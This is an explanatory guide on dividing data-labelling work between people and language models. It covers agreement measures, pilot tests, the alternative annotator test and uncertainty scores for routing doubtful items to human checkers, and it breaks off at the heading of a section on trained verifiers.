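# Dividing data-labelling work between people and language models

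## What labelling involves and the ways to divide it

Annotation, or labelling, means attaching a judgement, called a label, to each item in a data set. An item may be a sentence, a photograph or a whole conversation, and the label may be a category, a score or a marked span of text. For example, a research team might need to label 10,000 social-media posts as harmful or not harmful. Until recently, the work would have been done by the team's own members, students it had trained, or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform. Now the team can also use a language model.

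The team might want the labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled posts how to sort new ones, or to test an existing classifier. Or it may only want to know how common harmful posts are, in which case even a fairly accurate labeller can give a badly misleading estimate. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 posts are harmful, and the labeller catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags 450 posts correctly and 475 wrongly. The labeller is right on almost 95% of posts, yet the team would report that 9.25% of them are harmful when the true figure is 5%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) warns about this kind of error. It advises researchers to treat a model as a measuring instrument and to decide before labelling starts how accurate it has to be for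 their purpose.

### Codebooks and reference labels

A label such as "harmful" means little until someone defines it. Annotators follow a codebook, a written set of definitions and rules, and a good one answers questions that the label's name leaves open. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) print theirs in full in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. One of their tasks was to mark tweets as relevant or irrelevant to content moderation, the screening of posts by platforms. One rule that few annotators would guess unaided is that a tweet Twitter itself has flagged as "disputed" counts as irrelevant, because it is an example of moderated content and does not discuss moderation.

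Writing such rules is slow. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of religious themes in novels in which scholars met every week for two semesters to work through difficult cases. The paper's own project, on tutoring sessions, took two experts six months.

Reference labels, often called gold labels, are the ones a team treats as correct when it scores other annotators. Experts usually produce them by labelling a subset of the items and then resolving their disagreements. Fang and colleagues insist on keeping this subset out of the model's prompt and training data, because a model given the answers will score too well.

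Reference labels can be wrong, or there may be no single right answer. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, give the example of "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which may sound neutral or abusive depending on the tone. They also cite a data set of mostly implicitly toxic statements, on which human annotators reached only moderate agreement about what was harmful.

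### Measuring agreement

Nobody can look up whether a post is "really" harmful, so teams check whether annotators working separately reach the same label. Raw agreement, written P_o, is the share of items on which they do. It flatters annotators when one label is rare, because two people who mark nearly everything harmless will agree nearly all the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

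κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the agreement to expect if each annotator handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as they actually used. Suppose annotators A and B label 100 posts:

| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A: not harmful | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 posts, so P_o = 0.90. By chance, both would choose "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 of posts and "not harmful" on 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, which gives P_e = 0.804. Kappa is then 0.096 / 0.196, or about 0.49. If both annotators had marked half the posts harmful, the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

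A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Researchers often describe ranges between 0 and 1 with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", though James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that the thresholds are not universally accepted.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

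D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha works with more than two annotators, with missing labels, and with ordered scales as well as categories. For two annotators who have labelled everything, alpha is close to kappa but not exactly equal, although James calls them mathematically equivalent. They differ because alpha pools the two annotators' label counts and adjusts for small samples. On the table above, alpha is 0.492 and kappa is 0.490.

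Labellers can agree closely and still be wrong. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) used three Claude models to label the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. In a comparison with an earlier study's human coders, kappa was 0.67 to 0.80 between models but only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and people. The models may have shared a mistake, or the people may have been wrong, and kappa does not show which. Agreement between models is therefore no substitute for agreement with people. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) explicitly reports its kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 as human–model agreement, and measures agreement between people separately by having a second person label a sample blind.

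### From competition to sharing

*Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) was an early test of models as labellers. Later work keeps citing a March 2023 study in which Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT and crowd workers label 6,183 tweets and news articles, using the codebook written for their research assistants. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average, and each label cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed on 91% to 97% of texts, depending on a setting that controls randomness, while trained assistants agreed on 79% and crowd workers on 56%. Because the assistants' labels were the reference, the study could not show whether ChatGPT was more accurate than the assistants. The accuracy figures also exclude every text on which the assistants disagreed, presumably the hardest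 ones. Later that year, in *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) objected that such studies treated people and models as competitors, and proposed splitting a single data set between them.

Models have improved a great deal since. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran current models on 18 labelling tasks from a 2023 benchmark. The best new model beat GPT-4's 2023 score on all but two tasks. On implicit hate speech, the top score rose from GPT-4's 3.7 to 59.7 out of 100 in macro-F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight. But a much smaller classifier trained on human labels had reached 62.5 on that task in 2023, and such classifiers still beat the best new model on 9 of the 17 tasks where a comparison is possible. Labelling the 10,000 posts would cost between about 27 cents and $79, depending on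 the model.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 model configurations to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or a particular individual. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote of 48 people chosen for their background in linguistics or English was right 86.2% of the time, and only one person beat the model, with 95.7%. The participants also exposed an apparent conflict in the instructions, which classed "everyone" as plural although another rule seemed to make it generic. Many of them followed the other rule, and their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories.

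Some tasks are hard for both people and language models to label consistently. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language and found that neither the human nor the model labels agreed well enough to train a classifier on. On many other tasks, it has become hard to argue that people label better than models, and the useful question is what people should spend their time on.

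### Ways to divide 10,000 posts

The table gives rough human hours for each arrangement, based on 30 seconds per judgement and annotators disagreeing on a tenth of the posts. (Hartmann's participants took about 75 seconds per item on a harder task.) Every arrangement that uses a model also needs a test sample, but the table includes the hours for it only where people do no other labelling. Real projects often mix these arrangements.

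| Arrangement | What people do | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| People label everything | Two label each post, a third settles disagreements | 175 hours |
| The model labels everything | Label a test sample, say 500 posts twice | 8 hours |
| The model pre-labels, people review | Accept or change every label | About 63 hours |
| Both label independently | One person labels each post, another settles conflicts | 92 hours |
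| Routing | Label the posts sent to them, say 20% | 17 hours |
| Experts write rules, models apply them | Draft, test and revise the codebook | Weeks to months, at any number of posts |
| An agent organises the work | Set the goal, answer questions, check results | Depends on how often it asks |

Having people label everything is the slowest option, and it no longer guarantees human labels. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model on a summarising task. They were unsure how far this applies to other tasks, and workers have less to gain from cheating when they only have to pick a label such as "harmful" from a menu. Some workers are also careless. For one of the human benchmarks, Hartmann kept only 18 of 41 self-described English experts from a crowd platform. Still, Fang and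 colleagues point out that labelling by hand can be cheaper for a small project, once the team counts the hours spent writing and testing prompts.

Letting the model label everything takes almost no human time. A team can also use several models, as in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), where models labelled harmful election-related posts by majority vote and crowd workers checked a random sample. The main risk is consistent bias, which labelling more posts does not cancel. Kath and colleagues report that some models mark too few posts as abusive, while others, which developers had tuned towards caution, mark too many, and that each model errs in the same direction across data sets.

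In pre-labelling, the model labels each item first and a person accepts or changes its answer. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), the researchers checked every label a model had proposed for 257 papers and searched each paper for labels the model had missed. The time saved may be modest. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), experts who coded events from documents worked 25% faster when they could see the model's answers, and the table uses that figure. The main risk is anchoring. *CALICO* (2026) notes that seeing a model's suggestions can shift people's labels towards the model's.

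Independent labelling avoids this by hiding the model's answer until the person has chosen a label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this method, then had an expert settle disagreements. The model caught some clues that people had overlooked, such as "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. The drawback is that people must still label all the data.

A cheaper version replaces the person with a second model. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had pairs of models transcribe old French medical directories, while a person resolved conflicts and a final reviewer resolved what remained. People make mistakes too, and one reviewer in the trial accidentally left a whole entry blank. Agreement between the models settled over 85% of 13,595 fields. The method misses errors when both models give the same wrong answer, because nobody checks the fields on which they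 agree. Yi argues that such errors are rare if the models fail independently, and rarer still because two wrong transcriptions will usually differ. The second reason doesn't apply to the 10,000 posts, because with only two possible labels, two wrong models always agree. If each model is wrong on 10% of posts, about 100 errors would go unnoticed if their errors were independent, and 1,000 if they overlapped completely.

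Routing decides post by post whether a model or a person supplies the label, usually by sending people the posts on which the model seems least sure. This reduces human labelling time to whatever share the team chooses. When the model is wrong but seems sure, its label stands because the post is not sent to a person. *OLAF* (Imran and Zaman, 2025) describes a related method in which a model discards clearly irrelevant items before people start, and names the loss of rare but important items as the method's main risk. If 500 posts are harmful and the filter wrongly drops a tenth of them, 50 harmful posts are lost before anyone has read them.

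Experts can also write the rules instead of doing the labelling. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models applied a finished, human-written codebook to every transcript and had to support each label with a verbatim quotation, while three people coded fifty of the transcripts for comparison. This approach is worth the effort for large datasets, and perhaps only for those. He and colleagues mention a project on Chinese policy documents in which three experts spent three months refining the codebook, labelling about 500 paragraphs a week. If each expert labelled all of them, that comes to nearly 20,000 judgements, about as many as labelling the 10,000 posts twice. The effort made sense because the project had 3.3 million paragraphs to label. The risk is that a bad rule will cause the same mistake on every item it applies to, with no human annotator to question it.

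An annotation agent also takes over organising the work. It may run other models, draft rules and send people questions. People set the goal and check the results, but a poor early choice by the agent can affect all 10,000 labels.

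## Testing a model before giving it a share of the work

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a model will do on a new project, because the same model can do well on one task and badly on another. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models could stand in for human annotators. Every model tested passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a data set about loneliness, at least with the standard prompt. A team therefore needs to run a pilot on its own data before deciding how to divide the labelling between people and models.

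### Running the pilot

The team starts by drawing items at random from the whole collection, because posts picked by hand, or the first 200 in a file, may be easier or harder than the rest. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) advise researchers to label a small random sample themselves before testing any model, to find out where the codebook is unclear. The scored part of the pilot should then use new items, since a codebook revised to settle particular posts will work unusually well on those posts.

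Next, several people label every scored item separately, without seeing the model's answers. Seeing them would anchor people's labels and inflate the model's score. The tests below show why three people are better than two.

The team compares the model's labels with the human labels only after that. The model should get the same codebook as the people, and the team should fix the model version, prompt and settings it intends to use for the full job, because a model that passes with one prompt may fail with another.

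### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose the pilot has 1,000 posts, of which people marked 60 as harmful, and the model's labels compare with theirs like this:

| | People: harmful | People: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: harmful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Model: not harmful | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The model labels 950 of 1,000 posts correctly, or 95%, but misses half of the 60 harmful ones. A program that marked every post harmless would score 94%.

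Two other figures, recall and precision, reveal the problem. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the model finds, here 30 of 60, or 50%. Precision is the share of the model's "harmful" labels that are correct, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Teams should calculate both for every label. With more than two labels, a larger version of the same table (a confusion matrix) shows which ones the model mixes up. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) uses such tables to separate model mistakes from faults in the codebook. In its tests, a Llama model and a Gemma model both did worst on the catch-all category "other". When different models do badly on the same label, its definition may be at fault.

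Rare labels also need bigger pilots. If a model finds 30 of 60 harmful posts, its measured recall is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 62%. A pilot of 100 posts would contain about six harmful ones, and if the model found three of them, the interval would be 19% to 81%.

When a label is rare, a test set can include extra items that are likely to carry it, but the raw totals then no longer describe the full collection. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) did this with 500 passages translated from Pali. A panel of models agreed with the human labels on only 72.4% of passages when choosing between "valid", "minor error" and "major error". Yet it caught 97.4% of the passages with errors, and 64.5% of the passages it flagged had one. That second figure would fall to about 13% if only 5% of passages had errors and the panel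 flagged valid ones at the same rate.

The correction can also raise a model's score. Hartmann recalculated the scores for the pronoun "they" using the mix of meanings found in 1,116 real examples. The best model's accuracy rose to 98.6% because it had made no mistakes on the most common meaning.

Errors may also cluster in one part of the data, such as posts in a particular dialect, so the team should repeat the comparison for each subgroup it cares about. It can also repeat the comparison for subgroups of annotators. On a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues found four models that could replace a typical annotator from the whole pool. When they repeated the test within 13 demographic groups of annotators, three of the four failed for Latinx annotators. Only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model, passed in every group.

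### People as the standard of comparison

Whether a model that agrees with people on 80% of posts is good enough depends on how often people agree with each other. If two careful annotators agree on 98%, the model is well short of them. If they agree on 78%, the model is doing about as well as another person would, and a target of 95% would rule out every human annotator too.

Nakamura and colleagues made this comparison on 14 tasks from political science, with 100 texts for each. The three researchers and 13 models labelled every text using the same codebooks. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an average agreement with them of 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' agreement fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Texts that were hard for the researchers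 also tended to be hard for the models. On the higher-agreement tasks, the models matched one researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they didn't.

The human standard was probably low, however. The three coders had no training on the tasks and never discussed difficult cases, and their codebooks came from the descriptions in published articles. When the researchers rewrote one codebook with clearer rules, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64, but two of the small older ones got worse. A team that doesn't clarify its codebook before testing risks approving a model because the annotators were just as inconsistent.

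Matching human labellers is also not always enough. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, the model beat trainee linguists and did about as well as a senior researcher, but nobody's labels were consistent enough to use.

### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two agreement scores by eye leaves room for luck and wishful thinking. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators, and they suggest 50 to 100 random items. With annotators A, B and C, it works as follows:

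1. Leave out A.
2. For each post, find the share of the remaining annotators (B and C) who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as A.
3. Count the posts on which the model's share is at least as high as A's, and divide by the number of posts. Call this ρ_f. Do the same for A, and call it ρ_h. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper.
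5. Repeat with B left out, then C, and correct the results for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. With three annotators, that means two.

The statistic in step 4 is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is ρ_h − ρ_f, n is the number of posts and s is the standard deviation of the post-by-post differences. Suppose that on 100 posts A is closer to the others on 10, the model is closer on 6, and they tie on 84. Then ρ_h = 0.94, ρ_f = 0.90, d̄ = 0.04 and s = 0.40.

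The result depends on ε. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. At 0.15, t is −2.75 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.004, so the model wins against A even though A was slightly better. At 0.1, t is −1.5 and p is about 0.07, so the model doesn't win. ε is largest for experts because their time costs most and their labels are the most reliable, but a model can therefore replace an expert while being noticeably worse. A team should choose ε before seeing the results and explain the choice.

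A project with three annotators can compare the model against their majority, but with two, leaving one out shows only whether the model agrees with the remaining annotator more than the omitted one does. If a project has a single trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting some non-experts and testing whether the model or the non-experts agree better with the expert. Weak human annotators make both tests easier to pass, so reports should always give the agreement among the human annotators beside the result.

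Rare labels cause problems here too. In one of the data sets, annotators gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed because it would have tied with the annotators on nearly every summary. The proposed fix weights each item by the inverse of its label's frequency, so that rare and common labels count equally overall. With 6 harmful posts in 100, each harmful post weighs about 16.7 and each harmless one about 1.06. This weighting reduces the effective sample size. By Calderon and colleagues' formula, those 100 posts carry as much information as about 23 equally weighted ones, which is below the minimum of 30 for the t-test. Their advice of 50 to 100 items is therefore too low for a task like this one.

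### Testing when different people label different items

Crowd workers often label a few items each and leave, so there is no fixed group from which to leave someone out. Omar and colleagues designed their version for this case. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, swaps one of the three for the model's label, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The swap may lower alpha by up to a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha), which is 0.04 if human alpha is 0.60. The model passes if the loss stays within this limit in at least 95% of the draws.

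They ran this test on 18 models and 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a data set, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% when a pass with any of up to five prompting methods counted, though this gave each model several chances. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 data sets. About 100 items were often enough for the test, but tasks with only two labels need more.

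One data set had independent correct answers, so the test itself could be checked against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works, although the task was sorting photographs into ten categories, where people agree closely. When human agreement is below 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model and the people share.

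### A benchmark of human consistency

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, found a much larger gap between models and people. They built seven data sets of 1,500 items, each with detailed guidelines. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items per data set, and the researchers used the annotators' questions to clarify the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each item independently.

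The researchers tested single models and a multi-agent annotator called ANT-OR, in which three copies of a model label each item with different prompts and a fourth reads their reasons and chooses the final label. The system learns from 200 human-labelled items per task. When it gets one wrong, it compares that item with two similar ones it got right, writes a rule to tell them apart, and uses the rule in later prompts. The table gives the percentage of labels that had enough human support to count as correct.

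| Task | Categories | People | Single model | ANT-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease privacy | 2 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| Billing scenarios | 31 | 94.7 | 79.8 | 92.6 |
| Medical entities | 22 | 82.8 | 16.1 | 35.9 |
| Social texts | 15 | 76.8 | 54.2 | 65.0 |
| Image attribution | 3 | 94.1 | 49.1 | 86.4 |
| Product images | 24 | 83.5 | 40.2 | 60.8 |
| Image–text relevance | 3 | 96.9 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
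| Average | | 88.9 | 59.9 | 74.7 |

The scoring favours people, because a model's label must match at least two of the five annotators to count as correct, while a person's label must match only one of the other four. The measure is also lenient when there are two categories, because a three-to-two split makes both answers correct. This helps to explain why all the scores on disease privacy were above 90% even though the annotators' kappa was only 0.39.

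Ke and colleagues also report that ANT-OR comes within two points of human consistency on average, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they calculate the model's figure by adding it to the five people as a sixth annotator, and 10 of the 15 pairs in that group are still pairs of people. On product images, the single model had a kappa of 0.76, against 0.81 for the people alone, even though it got only 40% of the labels right.

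Both underlying models date from 2025, so the best current ones may do better. But the gaps on medical entities and product images are too large for the scoring to explain, and they fit the general pattern that success depends heavily on the task.

### When the reference labels are in doubt

These comparisons are all harder to interpret if the human labels are unreliable. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) uses 2,530 messages from people seeking a therapist's advice. Earlier annotators had labelled each message with patterns of biased thinking, such as "mind reading" (assuming that others think badly of you). Where two annotators had labelled the same message, they agreed only 33.7% of the time. GPT-4 was far more consistent, with a kappa of 0.78 across five runs, but a model can make the same mistake in every run.

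To find out whether GPT-4's labels were better than the reference labels, the researchers took 101 messages on which the two differed. Three psychology experts, one of them a co-author, saw both sets of labels in random order, with the source hidden. They could choose either set, both or neither, or agree with one in part. Each expert favoured the model's labels and the reference labels almost equally often.

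On these messages, the experts' choices gave no reason to trust the reference labels over the model's, so counting every difference as a model error would have been unfair. The result doesn't show that the two sets were equally good, because experts who were guessing would also have split evenly. The experts barely agreed with each other (kappa was 0.20), and one of them rejected both answers 45% of the time. The study also doesn't cover messages on which the model and the reference agreed, where both could be wrong. Sharma and colleagues suspect the disagreement comes from the messages themselves. Many describe events and feelings without saying what the writer thought about them, and an annotator can't ask the writer, as a therapist would.

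A second look sometimes settles which label is right. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), experts re-examined disputed labels for laboratory tests of chemical compounds. They agreed with the models on some and with an existing database on at least one. In other cases, they found several categories reasonable. They had read the models' reasoning in some of these cases, which may have swayed them.

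People can also miss things consistently. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators were usually right when they marked an attribute of a speaker, but for many attributes they found only about half the cases. Suppose the same happened in the 1,000-post pilot, and experts decided that 10 of the model's 20 false alarms were harmful after all. The model would then have found 40 of 70 harmful posts, raising its recall to 57% and its precision to 80%. But rechecking only the disputed posts can never lower the model's measured accuracy, because it skips every post that the model and the annotators both got wrong. A fair recheck includes some posts on which they agreed and hides from the experts which labels came from the model.

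### All, some or none

Giving the model all the items is reasonable if human labellers agree well with each other and the model matches them on every label and subgroup that matters. Even then, small but consistent errors can distort research conclusions drawn from the labels, so the team still needs human labels to check and correct the results.

If people can't agree on the labels, the team should rewrite the codebook and run the pilot again on new items before giving the model any work. If agreement stays low, the texts may not contain the information that the labels require, in which case replacing the annotators won't help. If people do agree but the model performs much worse than they do, it should also get no share of the work, at least until the team has tried a better model or prompt.

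Most pilots will probably show that the model is good at only part of the job. Hartmann suggests that models take the common, easy cases and people take the rare, difficult ones. The pilot shows whether the model's labels are enough to split the work this way. A labeller like the Pali panel, which flags too much but misses little, can pass its flagged items to people and keep the rest. The model in the 1,000-post example misses too many harmful posts for that. On 10,000 posts with the same error rates, it would flag 500, and people who checked all of them would remove 200 false alarms. The 300 harmful posts it missed would still be among the 9,500 it labelled harmless, and people would need another way to find them.

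## Finding the items a model is likely to get wrong

To find the harmful posts that a model labels harmless, without reading every post with that label, the team needs to know which labels to distrust. An uncertainty score is a number meant to rise with the chance that a label is wrong. The team scores every post and has people check those with the highest scores.

### Telling a good score from a bad one

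A good uncertainty score ranks wrong labels above right ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

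Calibration is a separate property. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines a model as calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. A model that was 95% confident in its label for every post and got 95% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which posts to check. Calibration matters when the team treats a score as a probability, for example to estimate how many errors remain among the posts nobody checks.

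In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) compared several signals on five text-classification tasks with between 3 and 151 labels. They used eleven models that anyone can download, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The table gives average AUROCs, excluding two small Llama models.

| Signal | AUROC | Wrong labels found, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
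| None (posts chosen at random) | 0.50 | 100 |
| Ten runs of the same prompt | 0.57 | 135 |
| Stated confidence, as a percentage | 0.66 | 190 |
| Probability that the label is "true" | 0.74 | 250 |
| Probabilities of the labels themselves | 0.76 | 270 |

The last column is a rough conversion into practical terms. It assumes that 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, that people check the 2,000 posts with the highest scores, and that the scores of right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width. On those assumptions, even the best signal would miss nearly half of the wrong labels.

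### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model, in the same prompt, how confident it is. This adds a few words to each answer and works with any model.

The main weakness of asking a model how confident it is is that its scores cluster near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) says that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that 94.3% of ChatGPT's confidence scores on a set of news stories were between 0.8 and 1. On a set of sentence pairs, the labels ChatGPT was more confident about matched the human labels less often than those it was less confident about.

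How a model is asked for its confidence makes some difference. In Cook and Song's tests, asking for a percentage after the label gave an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.62 when the model gave the percentage first. Replacing the percentage with five phrases, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", improved calibration but lowered the AUROC to 0.64. That scale had the best average calibration of any method they tried, but several other methods were much better at finding errors.

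Stated confidence can still be useful. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, tested it at the online retailer Wayfair, where a model decides whether a photograph meets 11 rules for a product's main image. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was right on 69% of images with step-by-step reasoning and 68% without it. Counting every human decision as correct, 82% of the final decisions were right when people took the 20% of images with the lowest stated confidence, compared with about 75% if they had taken a random 20%. But more than a fifth of the labels left to the model were wrong.

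### Label probabilities

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities can be turned into a confidence for each label. Suppose the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.36 as its first token and gives "not" 0.60, and that after "not" it gives "harmful" 0.90. The label "not harmful" then has a probability of 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. Dividing by the total for the two labels gives the confidence:

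0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

Long labels tend to get lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Researchers often correct for length, but in Cook and Song's tests the corrections barely changed the AUROC.

The amount of computation depends on the number of labels, since the model has to score each one. Cook and Song cut the number of scoring steps by 88% to 96% on their three largest label sets by skipping tokens that the earlier part of a label had already determined. Replacing the labels with single letters is faster still, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points.

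Some commercial services don't return token probabilities, so Li and colleagues used stated confidence instead. Where token probabilities are available, a variant called P(True) doesn't change the original label. The model labels the post as usual, then answers a second prompt about whether that label is true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" is the confidence.

Probabilities also tend to be too high. In Cook and Song's tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.22 for the simplest version. They suggest rescaling the probabilities with a small set of human-labelled items, which would improve calibration without changing which posts rank highest. They did not test models with step-by-step reasoning. If a model reasons first, its reasoning may already determine the label, which would push the final probability towards 1 and make it less informative.

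### Disagreement between answers

A team can also collect several labels for each post and see how much they vary. The labels may come from repeated runs of one prompt, from reworded prompts or from different models. He and colleagues, who used disagreement between models to choose tutoring excerpts for experts, measure it with normalised vote entropy:

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here p_c is the share of votes for label c, and n is the number of votes. Suppose the votes of six models split 3, 2 and 1 among three labels. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the top of the fraction is 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.43 = 1.46. Dividing by log₂ 6, which is 2.58, gives 0.56. The score is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different label.

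With only two labels, six models can't all give different answers, so the score never gets near 1. A 5–1 split scores 0.25, a 4–2 split 0.36 and a 3–3 split 0.39. A team sorting posts into harmful and not harmful would send no posts to people if it used a cut-off of 0.5 from a project with more labels.

Running the same prompt ten times costs ten times as much as running it once, and disagreement between runs was the weakest signal of error in Cook and Song's comparison. Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT usually gave the same answer every time, which leaves most items tied at zero disagreement.

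Repetition may work better on problems that require some reasoning. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 graduate students ran models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times on each of a set of difficult science and mathematics questions. Agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.59 with whether the majority answer was right. In a side test on 50 science questions, repeated runs did slightly better than stated confidence and P(True), the reverse of Cook and Song's order, but the test was too small to rank the three reliably.

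**Reworded prompts.** In CoAnnotating, a 2023 experiment in dividing a data set between people and ChatGPT, Li and colleagues used seven versions of each prompt. Some changed the wording or the order of the text, and others turned the task into a true-or-false or multiple-choice question. One gave a proposed answer for ChatGPT to confirm or reject.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing which items ChatGPT would label: at random, by its average stated confidence, and by the entropy of its seven answers to each item. When they used confidence or entropy, ChatGPT labelled the items with the lowest uncertainty and people labelled the rest. ChatGPT's label for an item was the majority vote of its seven answers.

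The six data sets covered news topics, question types, paraphrases, changes in a word's meaning, attitudes to abortion, and online conversations that turn hostile. To judge each division, the researchers trained the same small classifier on the resulting labels and measured its macro-F1. They repeated this with ChatGPT labelling 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the items. Allocating items by the entropy of the seven answers gave a higher score than random allocation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, with an average gain of 4 points. The average gain was a little over 2 points for stated confidence and only 0.3 for entropy across repeated runs of a single prompt.

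The paper reports an improvement of up to 21%, based on a score of 55.9 against 46.2 for random allocation on the word-meaning task when ChatGPT labelled 60% of the items. The random score was probably low by chance, because random allocation scored 50.3 when ChatGPT labelled 80%. Only 10 of the 24 entropy results were significantly better than random, even at a lenient 10% level. On abortion and hostile conversations, giving ChatGPT any share of the labelling made the classifier worse than using human labels alone, whichever rule chose the items. The experiment supports rewording prompts over repeating them, but ChatGPT has improved so much since 2023 that the gains may not be the same size with newer versions.

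Disagreement between different models can help identify the items they are likely to get wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people was treated as correct. The models' majority vote was wrong on 9.1% of the pairs when all nine models agreed, and on 36.9% when at least one differed.

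Disagreement was a real warning of errors, but the models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs. Sending all of those to people would have caught about 250 of the 280 errors, but would have meant labelling two-thirds of the data by hand. People also disagreed on many of the pairs, so models would probably disagree less often on an easier task. Extra models are cheap compared with people. At the prices Ibrahim and Zaki found, labelling the 10,000 posts with even six copies of the most expensive model would cost less than $500.

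### A separately trained verifier

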